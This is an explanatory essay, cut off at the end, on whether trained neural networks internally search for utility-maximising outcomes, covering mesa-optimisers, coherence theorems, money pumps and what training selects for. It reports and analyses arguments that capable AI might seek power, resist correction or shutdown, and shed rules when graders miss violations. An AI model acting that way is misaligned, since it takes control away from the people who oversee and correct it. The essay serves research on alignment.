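# Do trained deep learning systems search for utility-maximising outcomes, and should alignment target systems that do?

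## What it means for a trained network to search for the best outcome

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of its theory describes an idealised agent that considers the outcomes its actions could bring about, scores each one and acts to get the best. Developers of present-day AI systems instead set up a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs well. No programmer specifies how the finished network reaches its decisions, so it might contain something like the idealised agent, or it might consist of many *heuristics*, learned rules that map features of a situation straight to an action without comparing outcomes.

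The statement that trained networks "maximise utility" can mean at least three things:

1. A claim about mechanism: a process inside the network generates possible plans, predicts where they lead, scores the results with a utility function and selects the plan with the best score.
2. A claim about description: an observer can describe the network's behaviour as though it maximised some utility function.
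3. A claim about research strategy: people who work on alignment should design their methods for *adversarial maximisers*, systems whose search will find and exploit any error in the criterion or the overseer that judges their plans.

The claim about description is weak. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that all behaviour fits the model of an expected utility maximiser, and that a system can fit this model without explicitly representing a utility function. One can make any behaviour fit by assigning utility 1 to whatever the system in fact does and 0 to everything else. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the example of a bottle cap, which counts as maximising utility if behaving like a bottle cap is what has utility. A more interesting description would use a simple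 utility function that predicts what the system does in new situations, but even a good prediction would not establish what mechanism produces the behaviour. The claim about research strategy also does not depend on whether today's networks search. Someone could accept it because a future system might search, or reject it while granting that some small network already does.

### Utility, reward and training

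A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, such that higher numbers are preferred. Where an action can have several outcomes, its *expected utility* is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a courier can take a short road or a long one. The short road gives an 80% chance of arriving early (utility 10) and a 20% chance of getting stuck (utility −20), so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The long road always gets the courier there slightly late (utility 6). An *expected utility maximiser* picks the action with the highest expected utility, which here is the long road, even though the short road would probably turn out better.

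The size of these numbers means nothing by itself. If we double every utility and add 5, the two roads come to 13 and 17, and the choice stays the same. In general, a utility function that captures an agent's preferences is unique only up to changes of this kind, a result that *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) traces to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A researcher who looks for a utility function in a network is therefore looking for numbers that rank outcomes.

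*Reward*, by contrast, is part of the training process. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, designers supply a function that assigns a number to each experience, and the training process uses that number to change the network's weights. The network need not represent the reward, and training does not guarantee that the network will aim at it. Developers can switch off the reward signal after training without changing how the network acts.

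Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. A policy describes only what the system does, so a list of instructions, a formula and a search can all produce the same one.

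The usual training procedure is *gradient descent*. It starts from a measure of error, the loss L, and computes for every weight which small change would lower it. Then it changes all the weights θ a little in that direction, by a step of size η, and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Gradient descent is a search through possible settings of a network's weights, but this does not show whether the trained network also searches.

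*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, says that standard search algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to narrow down what remains. Some game-playing systems search because their designers built the search in. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that explores a branching tree of possible moves. AlphaZero relies on a perfect simulator of the game's rules. Its successor MuZero learns its own *transition model*, a representation of how each action changes the state of the environment, and uses it to search. The dispute is over whether networks without a built-in search routine also search.

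### The 2019 definition of an optimiser

Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is one such system, which they call the *base optimiser*. The criterion it uses to select networks, such as average reward, is the *base objective*. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, it is a *mesa-optimiser* (from a Greek prefix chosen as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses in its own search is the *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

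Programmers specify the base objective, but they don't choose the mesa-objective, which is whichever objective training found that gave good performance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish *outer alignment*, which means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, from *inner alignment*, which means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

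The definition soon drew objections, one of which concerned humans. In the 2019 paper's own example, evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced brains that plan for other ends, as when people decide not to have children. Yet a person who walks to the kitchen or talks to a colleague rarely lists options and scores them. Critics guessed that a brain weighs three or four alternatives at most for a typical decision, that it relies mostly on heuristics, and that no part of it holds an explicit objective function. Defenders answered that people do sometimes plan in the way the definition requires, and that a criterion spread over the connections between neurons might still count as represented. How strictly to read "explicitly" remained unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" exists.

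Another objection was that small networks can pursue the wrong goal without any search. Suppose an agent earns reward for opening chests and needs keys to do it. If keys are scarce during training, it can do well with the simple heuristic of moving towards the nearest key in sight and otherwise following the wall. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same network will keep collecting keys that serve no purpose. It competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, but it is not a mesa-optimiser because it does no search.

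Critics who took this example seriously preferred to define goals by behaviour. They worried about systems whose abilities carry over to a new situation but whose apparent goal turns out to be the wrong one, whatever goes on inside them. *Searching for Search* quotes a behavioural definition from the alignment researcher Alex Flint, who defines an optimising system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from many starting points and despite disturbances. This definition suits an agent in its environment but fits the computation inside a network poorly, because an image classifier also narrows a vast range of inputs, layer by layer, to a single answer, and few people would call that a search for outcomes.

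Evan Hubinger defended the structural definition on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In his example, a network trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. Later it faces larger mazes in which the arrow stands somewhere in the middle. A network that aims for the end of the maze and one that aims for the arrow behave identically throughout training, so behaviour in training cannot tell an observer which of them gradient descent has produced. Hubinger concludes that researchers must ask what kinds of internal structure training favours. (His paper also argues that training favours search in varied environments.)

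His example shows that behaviour in training can leave the goal undetermined. It does not show that we should look for search in particular, since two sets of heuristics can also agree in training and diverge later. More recent work tends to separate having a goal from searching. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, treat a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, allows different means in different environments, and persists during the action. A network could have such a state without ever comparing it with an alternative. *On Goal-Models* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models, which represent how an agent wants the world to be. Finding a goal inside a network is therefore only a first step towards showing that it searches, because the network must also be shown to compare outcomes.

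### Selection and control

The 2019 definition leaves out many systems that reach targets without considering alternatives. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) distinguishes two meanings of "optimisation". In *selection*, a process can try many candidates, learn how good each is, and output the best. Only the final output matters. In *control*, a system takes a single path through the world. It cannot go back, and every step affects what it can do next.

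A thermostat is the simplest case of control. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. Demski also counts plants as control systems, describing them as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things with no apparent target stored anywhere. A guided missile that computes its course from a formula compares no candidates, so it is not an optimiser under the 2019 definition, even though it may track its target with a simple model of the world and may represent its objective.

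A chess program does both selection and control. It examines many continuations to choose a move, which is selection, and it is a controller because each move in a real game is final. Demski thinks that search inside a controller is the best known way to build powerful controllers. We can measure the program's control by how well it does in the real game, and its selection by how good its choices are according to its own model of the game, which limits how well the search can do.

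The distinction also matters for safety. *Selection vs Control* allows that a system that steers by feedback could push the world in a harmful direction with great force. But Demski expects such a system to fail differently, with severe misalignment but no betrayal planned in advance.

### Six conditions for internal search

Because people mean different things by search, it helps to break the claim about mechanism into parts that an experimenter could look for. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A finer checklist has six conditions:

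1. Candidate plans: the network represents more than one course of action.
2. Predicted outcomes: it represents what each course of action would lead to.
3. An evaluation: it scores or ranks those outcomes.
4. Selection by score: one candidate wins because of its evaluation.
5. A selection that decides the action: the winning candidate determines what the system does.
6. One evaluation that holds across situations: the same standard ranks outcomes in new circumstances.

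Requiring a single evaluation goes beyond what Bush and colleagues ask for. Without one, a network could run a real search in every situation and still have no overall goal, because its standard for ranking outcomes might change between situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, though they admit in a footnote that this is unclear.

Some familiar systems meet only part of the list. A deep Q-network, a common type of reinforcement learning agent, estimates the future reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. This selection by score determines what the agent does, but the candidates are single actions, and the network may produce its estimates without predicting any outcome.

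The conditions also have to leave the form of the candidates open, because a system can search without listing every option. Human chess players often look for threats, which rule out whole families of moves without anyone listing them. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before each output. *Searching for Search* infers that a transformer could not do much explicit listing and scoring of positions within that limit. A later essay, *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), warns that investigators who define search too narrowly may miss the search that is there.

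### One maze, three mechanisms

For example, an agent might be in a maze of six squares, with a lower corridor of three squares and an upper corridor of three. Each lower square has an opening to the one above it. The agent starts at the lower left, and the exit is at the lower right. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall.

A *lookup table* with six entries, one action for each square, lists "right" for the lower left and "right" for the lower middle, so it reaches the exit in two moves. A *feedback controller* also takes two moves. It senses the exit's position relative to the agent and steps to close the horizontal distance first, then the vertical. A *depth-limited planner* uses its transition model of the maze to simulate all 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four moves. A sequence scores 10 points for reaching the exit minus 1 for each move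 made on the way, or −4 if it never reaches the exit. The planner makes the first move of the best sequence and then plans again. Going right twice scores 8, the highest score available.

If we close the passage between the lower middle and the lower right and update the planner's map, the table and the controller both send the agent into the new wall repeatedly. The controller does this because the only remaining distance to the exit is horizontal, and it always responds to that by moving right. Two of the planner's 256 sequences still reach the exit, both through the upper corridor with a score of 6, and the planner follows one of them.

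If we then reopen the passage and move the exit to the upper middle square, the table still leads to the exit's old position. The controller goes right, then up, and reaches the exit because its rule refers to the exit's current position. The planner also reaches the exit, so it is the only one that handles both changes.

Psychologists use a version of this test on rats. Abel and Ho describe how experimenters move the water in a maze and, if a rat stops running to the old spot after minimal new training, take that as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. In the six-square maze, the feedback controller passes the test, which suggests that moving the target can distinguish goals from fixed routines but not search from steering. Blocking the corridor does distinguish search from steering, at least among these three systems.

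Even this result could come from a bigger table that does no searching. The maze has seven passages, each open or closed, which makes 128 layouts. With six positions for the agent and six for the exit, a table of 6 × 6 × 128 = 4,608 entries could hold a correct move for every case with a route, and its behaviour would match a perfect planner's. Someone could fill it in by running a planner on each case beforehand, so all the searching would be done before the table was used. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* states that a purely tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimiser.

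Failure is also ambiguous evidence, because a system can search for the best outcome and still fail. If the planner looks three moves ahead instead of four, no sequence reaches the exit once the passage has closed. All 64 candidates score −3, so the search can't rank them. A planner with an outdated map would also walk into the wall. Arghal and colleagues argue more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. A real network has far too many possible inputs to test one by one. Its behaviour can make one mechanism much more plausible than another, but the six conditions concern what happens inside the network.

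### Probes and causal interventions

As a network processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from them. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It multiplies the weights by the activations g, adds up the products to get a score l_k = w_k · g, and picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict from the activations which way an agent will turn several moves from now, the network carries information about the agent's future path. But the probe might be computing the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues also train baseline probes on the raw input. If probes do well on the activations and poorly on the input, that suggests the network computed the answer. Even then, a probe finds only a correlation, and it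 may be reading something other than what researchers think. *Searching for Search* gives the example of probes that appear to read "king safety" from AlphaZero's activations but might be picking up the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety.

A *causal intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change, replace or delete some activations and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one input, store some of its activations, and write them over the corresponding activations during a run on another input. Sen Sharma and colleagues stored activations from a language model that was about to write a certain operation in Python. When they inserted these activations into a run on a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. The activations must have carried some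 information about which operation to perform, since the code for it differs between the two languages.

Interventions can mislead too. Pieces of information inside a network depend on one another, so an edit meant to make it treat the king as safe may also disturb other information. Deletions can also miss a component that matters, because other parts of the network may be able to do the same job. Attention heads are components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked 122 of them from reading the task, the model still mostly wrote the right code, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. Yet those 122 heads were enough to keep the model largely on task when they were the only heads in the upper layers that could read it.

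The two tools test some of the six conditions better than others. Researchers can use a probe to look for candidate plans and predicted outcomes, and an intervention to show that a represented plan determines the action. Selection by score is harder to establish because it requires evidence of the rejected candidates, and of an evaluation that, if changed, would have led the network to choose one of them.

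## Do rationality theorems show that capable agents maximise utility?

Researchers could predict a good deal about capable AI systems without looking inside them if one well-known argument were sound. It starts from theorems about rational choice and runs as follows:

1. Useful, capable agents will not be exploitable: nobody will be able to lead them through a series of choices that leaves them certainly worse off by their own standards.
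2. An agent that is not exploitable maximises expected utility for some utility function.
3. Expected utility maximisers gather resources and resist attempts to correct or stop them.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines a version of this argument, which he calls "the EU argument" (EU stands for expected utility). Critics often attribute it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, although Bales notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced.

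### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best known of the theorems, from 1944, concerns preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent whose preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
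- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability to one that gives B with the same probability, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same in both.

Preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that, for any lotteries L and M,

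$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_o P_L(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_M(o)\,U(o)$$

where the sign on the left means "is at least as good as". The courier from the previous section can illustrate where the numbers come from. For the courier, arriving early is best, getting stuck is worst, and arriving slightly late is in between. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the courier is indifferent between certainly arriving slightly late and a gamble with probability p of arriving early and 1 − p of getting stuck. With utilities of 10, 6 and −20, that probability is 26/30, or about 87%. The short road offers only an 80% chance of arriving early, so the courier takes the long one. In this way the preferences come first, and the utilities are a record of them.

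With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten utilities are enough to work out every choice of an agent that satisfies the axioms. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah regards the theorem mainly as a way to describe choices compactly. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes get high utilities.

The theorems are also not about exploitation. To conclude that an agent maximises utility because it cannot be exploited, we would have to show that an agent that breaks an axiom can be exploited.

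### A money pump

Suppose an agent choosing between two laptops prefers the one that is better on at least two of price, speed and battery life. Laptop A is the cheapest, the second fastest and the worst on battery life. B is the second cheapest, the slowest and the best on battery life. C is the most expensive, the fastest and the second best on battery life. A beats B on price and speed, B beats C on price and battery life, and C beats A on speed and battery life. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity.

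An agent prefers laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and has 10 coins, and it will pay one coin for any swap to a laptop it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again and only 7 coins. Another round will leave it with 4, and this kind of repeatable loss is called a *money pump*. No utility function over the laptops fits the agent's preferences, because it would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

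The pump works because the agent considers each offer on its own. An agent that knows the three offers in advance, and knows that trading stops once it refuses one, can reason backwards from the last. If it held B, it would accept the last swap and end up with A, three coins poorer. So when it holds C, it is really choosing between keeping C and ending up with A. It prefers C, so it refuses the second swap, having paid one coin for a swap it wanted. Philosophers have devised more elaborate pumps for agents that plan ahead, but these also depend on assumptions about which offers arrive and how the agent reasons about them.

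Shah gives the usual reason to expect useful agents to be immune to such pumps: people could hardly expect to spot an exploitable flaw in an agent much smarter than they are, because the agent would have spotted it too. But he adds that the agent might leave a flaw alone if fixing it were not worth the effort. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts likewise expects advanced AI to become coherent only up to the point where further coherence stops being worthwhile. Humans have inconsistent preferences and still do useful work. Being useful therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid large and frequent losses, which is a weaker requirement than obeying the axioms exactly.

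### Agents that decline to rank some options

Critics have attacked the completeness axiom most. An agent might have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. For example, it may be unable to rank a violin against a painting. If it were indifferent, adding 10 coins to the violin would make it prefer the violin. But an agent that can't rank the two may still be unable to rank them after the coins are added, even though it prefers the violin with the coins to the violin alone.

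This looks exploitable. The agent starts with the violin and 10 coins. A trader offers the painting for both, and the agent may accept because it has no preference against the swap. The trader then offers the violin alone for the painting, and again the agent may accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the violin but has lost the 10 coins.

The agent can protect itself by never taking an option that it ranks below one it has already given up. After trading the violin and 10 coins for the painting, it refuses the plain violin and keeps the painting. It doesn't rank the painting below what it started with, so it is not worse off by its own standards. To follow this rule, the agent must remember its earlier choices, but it doesn't have to fill the gap in its ranking.

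No utility function over possessions describes this agent. It was willing to swap the violin and 10 coins for the painting, so the painting would need at least as much utility as the violin and coins. If the agent had started with the painting, it could also have swapped that for the plain violin, so the plain violin would need at least as much utility as the painting. The plain violin would then need at least as much utility as the violin and coins, which contradicts the agent's one clear preference.

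Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses the possibility of such agents to object to the whole argument. Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents must either be representable as expected utility maximisers or be liable to pursue *dominated strategies*, which are strategies certainly worse than some available alternative. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show this, because it assumes completeness. One commenter objected that the title is wrong because theorems about coherence plainly exist. Thornley replied that theorems exist in this looser sense, but cannot establish what the argument needs. The commenter also found completeness reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that lacks it.

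A better reason to expect gaps to close is that agents make many choices and can plan them together. Suppose an agent judges outcomes on two measures and prefers a change only if it improves at least one and worsens neither. One deal would add 3 to the first measure and take 1 from the second, and another would do the reverse. The agent has no preference between accepting and declining either deal alone, so it might decline both. But accepting both would add 2 to each measure, so an agent that plans ahead will treat them as a package. More generally, if the agent can randomise between plans, a plan maximises some weighted sum of the two measures whenever no other plan improves one without worsening the other.

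Within a single planning problem, then, a careful agent with gaps in its preferences can look just like a utility maximiser. But the weights it acts on depend on which plans are available and which acceptable plan it happens to pick, so they may be quite different in the next problem. An agent can therefore be unexploitable without evaluating outcomes the same way in every situation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this to design tool-like AI systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but can't be represented by any single utility function.

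Some also question the independence axiom. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $50. On heads, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $50. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 50 = $499,975 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The usual money pumps against agents that violate independence assume that an agent stops caring about what would have happened on heads once it has seen tails. An agent that pays doesn't reason this way, so those pumps give it little reason to accept the axiom. This weakens an argument for having a utility function, but the agent may still obey the axiom, so the example leaves open whether it has a utility function.

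### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Someone who wants to keep the conclusion that unexploitable agents maximise utility can always do so, by letting utility depend on the whole history of what happens and what the agent does. Shah's objection is that this rescue makes the conclusion empty. His example is a robot that only twitches, because a random number generator drives its motors. Nobody can exploit the robot, since it has nothing that a trader could call a preference. Yet the 1-or-0 utility function from the previous section makes it a perfect maximiser. For the robot's policy π, that function is

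$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot earns 1 at every step, which is the most that anything can earn. (If episodes can end, the function needs an amendment: utility has to stay at 0 for ever after the first deviation. Otherwise a maximiser might deviate once to avoid an early end and collect more later.)

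The same construction makes the laptop buyer coherent, because a utility function over histories can rank "pay three coins and get laptop A back" above every other history. It also treats laptop A before the trades and laptop A after them as different options, so no record of an agent's choices could ever prove that its preferences are circular.

Shah concludes that the theorem cannot show by itself that advanced AI would be dangerous, or even that it would have goals. He gives the example of a deterministic world that an AI can predict perfectly, where probabilities don't matter and the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Few people would infer an AI takeover from the fact that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. He adds that even an intelligent system could lack goals, because it might contain excellent knowledge of how to bring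 about various outcomes without that knowledge affecting what it does. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky and broadly agrees with Shah, though it treats the issue as more complex than he did.

The theorem rules out more behaviour if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, with no record of the agent's actions. The laptop buyer's first and last snapshots differ only in that the buyer has three fewer coins at the end, so its trades were a mistake if it values coins at all. But applying this to an AI system assumes that the system has preferences over snapshots, and therefore cares what state the world ends up in, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

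*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* tries to save part of the original claim by arguing that if it is *useful* to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. This seems right. To predict the twitching robot with its utility function, an observer would first need a list of its twitches, so the function saves no work. In contrast, assuming that a chess program tries to win lets an observer predict many of its moves. But we have to examine a particular system to find out whether such a model is useful, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will be.

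Others have argued that size limits which policies an AI can follow. A policy with an unrelated response to every possible history would need a table larger than the physical universe, so any AI that people can build must be far more regular. This excludes most conceivable behaviour, but not the twitching robot, which is easy to build from a random number generator and a few motors.

### Utility functions that do not favour taking over

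The third step of the argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, which Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes as the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, such as self-preservation, keeping one's present desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources. For example, an agent that only cares about one house might still want power over the surrounding country, because more power makes the house a little safer. It would resist a shutdown for the same reason.

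Formal versions of the thesis need assumptions about the utility function. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assume that extra resources would let the agent reach strictly higher utility, which is false of the twitching robot. Alex Turner instead draws the reward for each state at random. He proves that for most draws, an agent that cares enough about the distant future tends to steer towards positions that keep more final states within reach. The robot's function is then a rare exception. But this result applies to a real system only if training produces functions that resemble the randomly drawn ones.

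*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a recent essay posted under the pseudonym "deep" on the forum LessWrong, disputes this step. It argues that a system can have a valid utility function and be both useful and harmless, because utility can depend on the agent's own actions as well as on the state of the world. Its example is a trading system with a reference agent that maximises profit. A second agent gets utility 1 for copying the reference agent whenever the reference agent would choose a legal action, and utility 1 for making no trade whenever the reference agent would choose an illegal one.

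Suppose a legal trade would earn 5, an illegal one 9, and no trade 0. The reference agent breaks the law and earns 9, while the second agent does nothing. When the most profitable trade is legal, the two agents earn the same. The second agent's ranking of actions has no cycles or gaps, so nobody can money-pump it. Its rule is clumsy, though, because it gives up the 5 that the legal trade would have earned. An agent whose utility function ranked legal trades by profit and put all illegal trades at the bottom would earn the 5 and be just as coherent.

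The essay also describes agents with preferences over only a small part of the world. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they consider only legal moves, so they never try to hack the opponent's computer. One reader of Shah's essay sketched a hypothetical case in which even such a program could interfere with other software. A learning program that searches more widely early in a game could use up the computer's memory. The operating system might respond by shutting down other programs, which would free memory for the search and improve its results, so training could reinforce the wider early search. A narrow objective can thus have side effects outside its scope, but the program in this story never represents the other programs, and it has no reason to plan for these effects or to stop an engineer from setting a memory limit.

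Preferences over actions can also be unsafe if the agent adds up its actions over time instead of judging only its present action. An agent that wants to twitch as much as possible over the next thousand years has a reason to guard its power supply. Similarly, a trading system that wants to make as many legal trades as possible might use legal means to prevent its shutdown. Turner has found that preferences over whole trajectories can favour seeking power more than preferences over states do.

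The distinction matters for correction because some things people want from AI depend on how events unfold, and the final state alone cannot show whether they were met. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* separates preferences over future states from every other kind of preference. An agent that wanted only for humans to end up in control, which is a preference over future states, could take control away from people and give it back later. A preference for humans to remain in control throughout rules that out. An agent with this second preference can be coherent, so coherence does not imply resistance to correction.

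### The reply from how people build AI systems

Defenders of the original argument can accept that the theorem does not prove their conclusion, and support it instead with facts about how AI systems come to exist. They have three reasons to think that these systems will choose actions based on their outcomes.

Training is one reason to expect capable agents to behave coherently. Yudkowsky replies to the triviality objection that nearly any reinforcement learning environment that rewards later results will give lower scores to strategies that run in circles. The laptop buyer who ends where it started, minus three coins, scores worse than one that keeps its coins. A network could in principle value circular trades for their own sake and still be coherent, but training would remove this preference because it does badly on the outcomes developers measure. He adds that, for the same reason, animals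 mostly behave as though they had ranked desires. Developers already train language models with rewards for reaching results that a program can check. As tasks get longer, this selects for systems better at steering towards results over long periods.

Competition may also push agents towards coherence. In a pretend classroom stock market, most of the students might not care about money and just want the prices to show funny numbers. They will pass up easy profits, so the market as a whole will be incoherent. But the defenders point out that these students will soon run out of money, and that trades will then mostly come from those who act coherently. Companies that deploy AI may be in a similar position. Shah himself, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, thinks it quite likely that superintelligent AI would be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency. A commenter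 there argues that designers of alternatives have to solve efficiency and safety together, and that competitive pressure may push their systems back towards approximating goal-directed agents.

Finally, systems may change themselves. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace argues against Shah that coherence arguments have consequences for behaviour. An agent with even weak goals has a reason to reform itself if its inconsistencies get in the way of those goals. On this view, the theorems describe a direction of change. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extends the idea with a thought experiment about a sealed box of AI systems that makes centuries' worth of intellectual progress before anyone opens it. The systems may begin with habits learned from human text, but the essay argues that, over so much time, selection for what achieves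 results would dilute those habits until almost everything came from selection.

These reasons are much better than the theorem on its own, and together they make some concern with outcomes very likely in systems that carry out long tasks. They support the more frightening conclusion less well. Training can only remove preferences that lower the score, so a preference for keeping a rule can survive if breaking the rule never raises the score during training. But if breaking it does raise the score and the graders fail to notice, training works against the rule. Which of these happens depends on the tasks and the graders. "Deep" concedes that this is a practical problem for constrained systems, since a trading firm learns its profits every day but may wait years for a court ruling.

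The argument from self-modification has a similar limit. Pressure to remove inconsistencies would fix the laptop buyer's preferences, but it would not change the trading system that ranks illegal trades last, because that ranking is already consistent. Anyone who predicts that an agent will discard its constraints has to assume that they are obstacles to what it really wants. "Deep" compares a rule about asking permission, which a person may resent, with the wish to be kind to a partner, which the person would not want to lose. Nobody knows how to tell which of these a trained constraint would resemble in a very advanced system.

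While people remain in charge of deployment, competition also pushes developers to restrain their agents, because customers do not want an agent that breaks the law or drains their accounts on its own initiative. "Deep" expects this protection to weaken as systems approach superintelligence and people hand them broader authority. At this point the disagreement is about developers, markets and training methods, and depends little on the axioms. Bales similarly suggests that working out what sort of goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop can matter more than finding the right formal model of its decisions.

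### What the theorems establish about internal structure

The theorems give no direct support to the claim that trained networks search for the best outcome, because they relate an agent's choices to one another without describing how the agent makes them. For example, the larger lookup table for the six-square maze makes the same choices as a perfect planner, so any utility function that represents one represents the other.

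Coherent behaviour could still be indirect evidence of search. A network of limited size cannot store a separate answer for every situation, so if its choices fit one simple utility function across a wide variety of new situations, some process inside it must generate them. That process might be a search, or only a feedback rule like the maze controller's.

A system can also search over outcomes without maximising utility. Suppose a planner generates several ways to acquire a laptop, predicts which laptop each would bring, compares the laptops on price, speed and battery life, and carries out the plan whose laptop wins on two of the three. This is search in the full sense, but the planner's preferences can form a cycle. A trader could then charge it one coin for each of three swaps and leave it with the laptop it started with.

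## What training selects for

Rationality theorems don't show how an agent arrives at its choices, so people have tried to infer this from how developers train networks. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score, but very different networks can earn the same score. People disagree about whether gradient descent tends to find networks that compare outcomes each time they act or networks that rely on many heuristics.

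### Search adapts to new situations

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives generalisation as one reason training might select for search. Training can tune heuristics that have to work in every situation the network will meet, or it can build a procedure that finds a good action for the situation at hand. The paper measures both kinds of work in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

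Suppose an environment contains N situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. It costs f(x) of them to build a network that can do x bits of search whenever it acts, and the rest go into heuristics, spread evenly over the N situations. The network can apply all of its own search to the situation it is in, so each situation receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

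bits in total. The model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest.

The paper doesn't specify f, but we can try P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 50.5 bits per situation, compared with 50 without search. With 100 situations, the best choice is x = 5, which gives 12.5 bits compared with 10. With 200, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on search, which gives 10 bits compared with 5. So the best share of the budget to spend on search grows as the environment becomes more varied.

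Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. If the 200 situations fell into 20 groups, and one policy worked for each whole group, N would effectively be 20 and search would have almost no advantage. A network also has limited computation for each decision, which caps x. With a cap of 2 bits, each of 100 situations would receive 11.6 bits instead of 12.5.

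The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need search to do it. Chess has too many positions for a separate rule in each, and Hubinger and colleagues think a deep Q-network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play it well. They also suspect that tasks involving people favour search. A network that predicts what people will do needs to represent how they choose between options, and it could reuse that machinery for its own choices.

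### One search procedure can replace many rules

The other main argument concerns compression. A list of 10,000 left or right turns through a maze takes 10,000 bits to record. A path-finding program is the same length whatever the size of the maze, so it is shorter than the list once the maze is big enough. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one.

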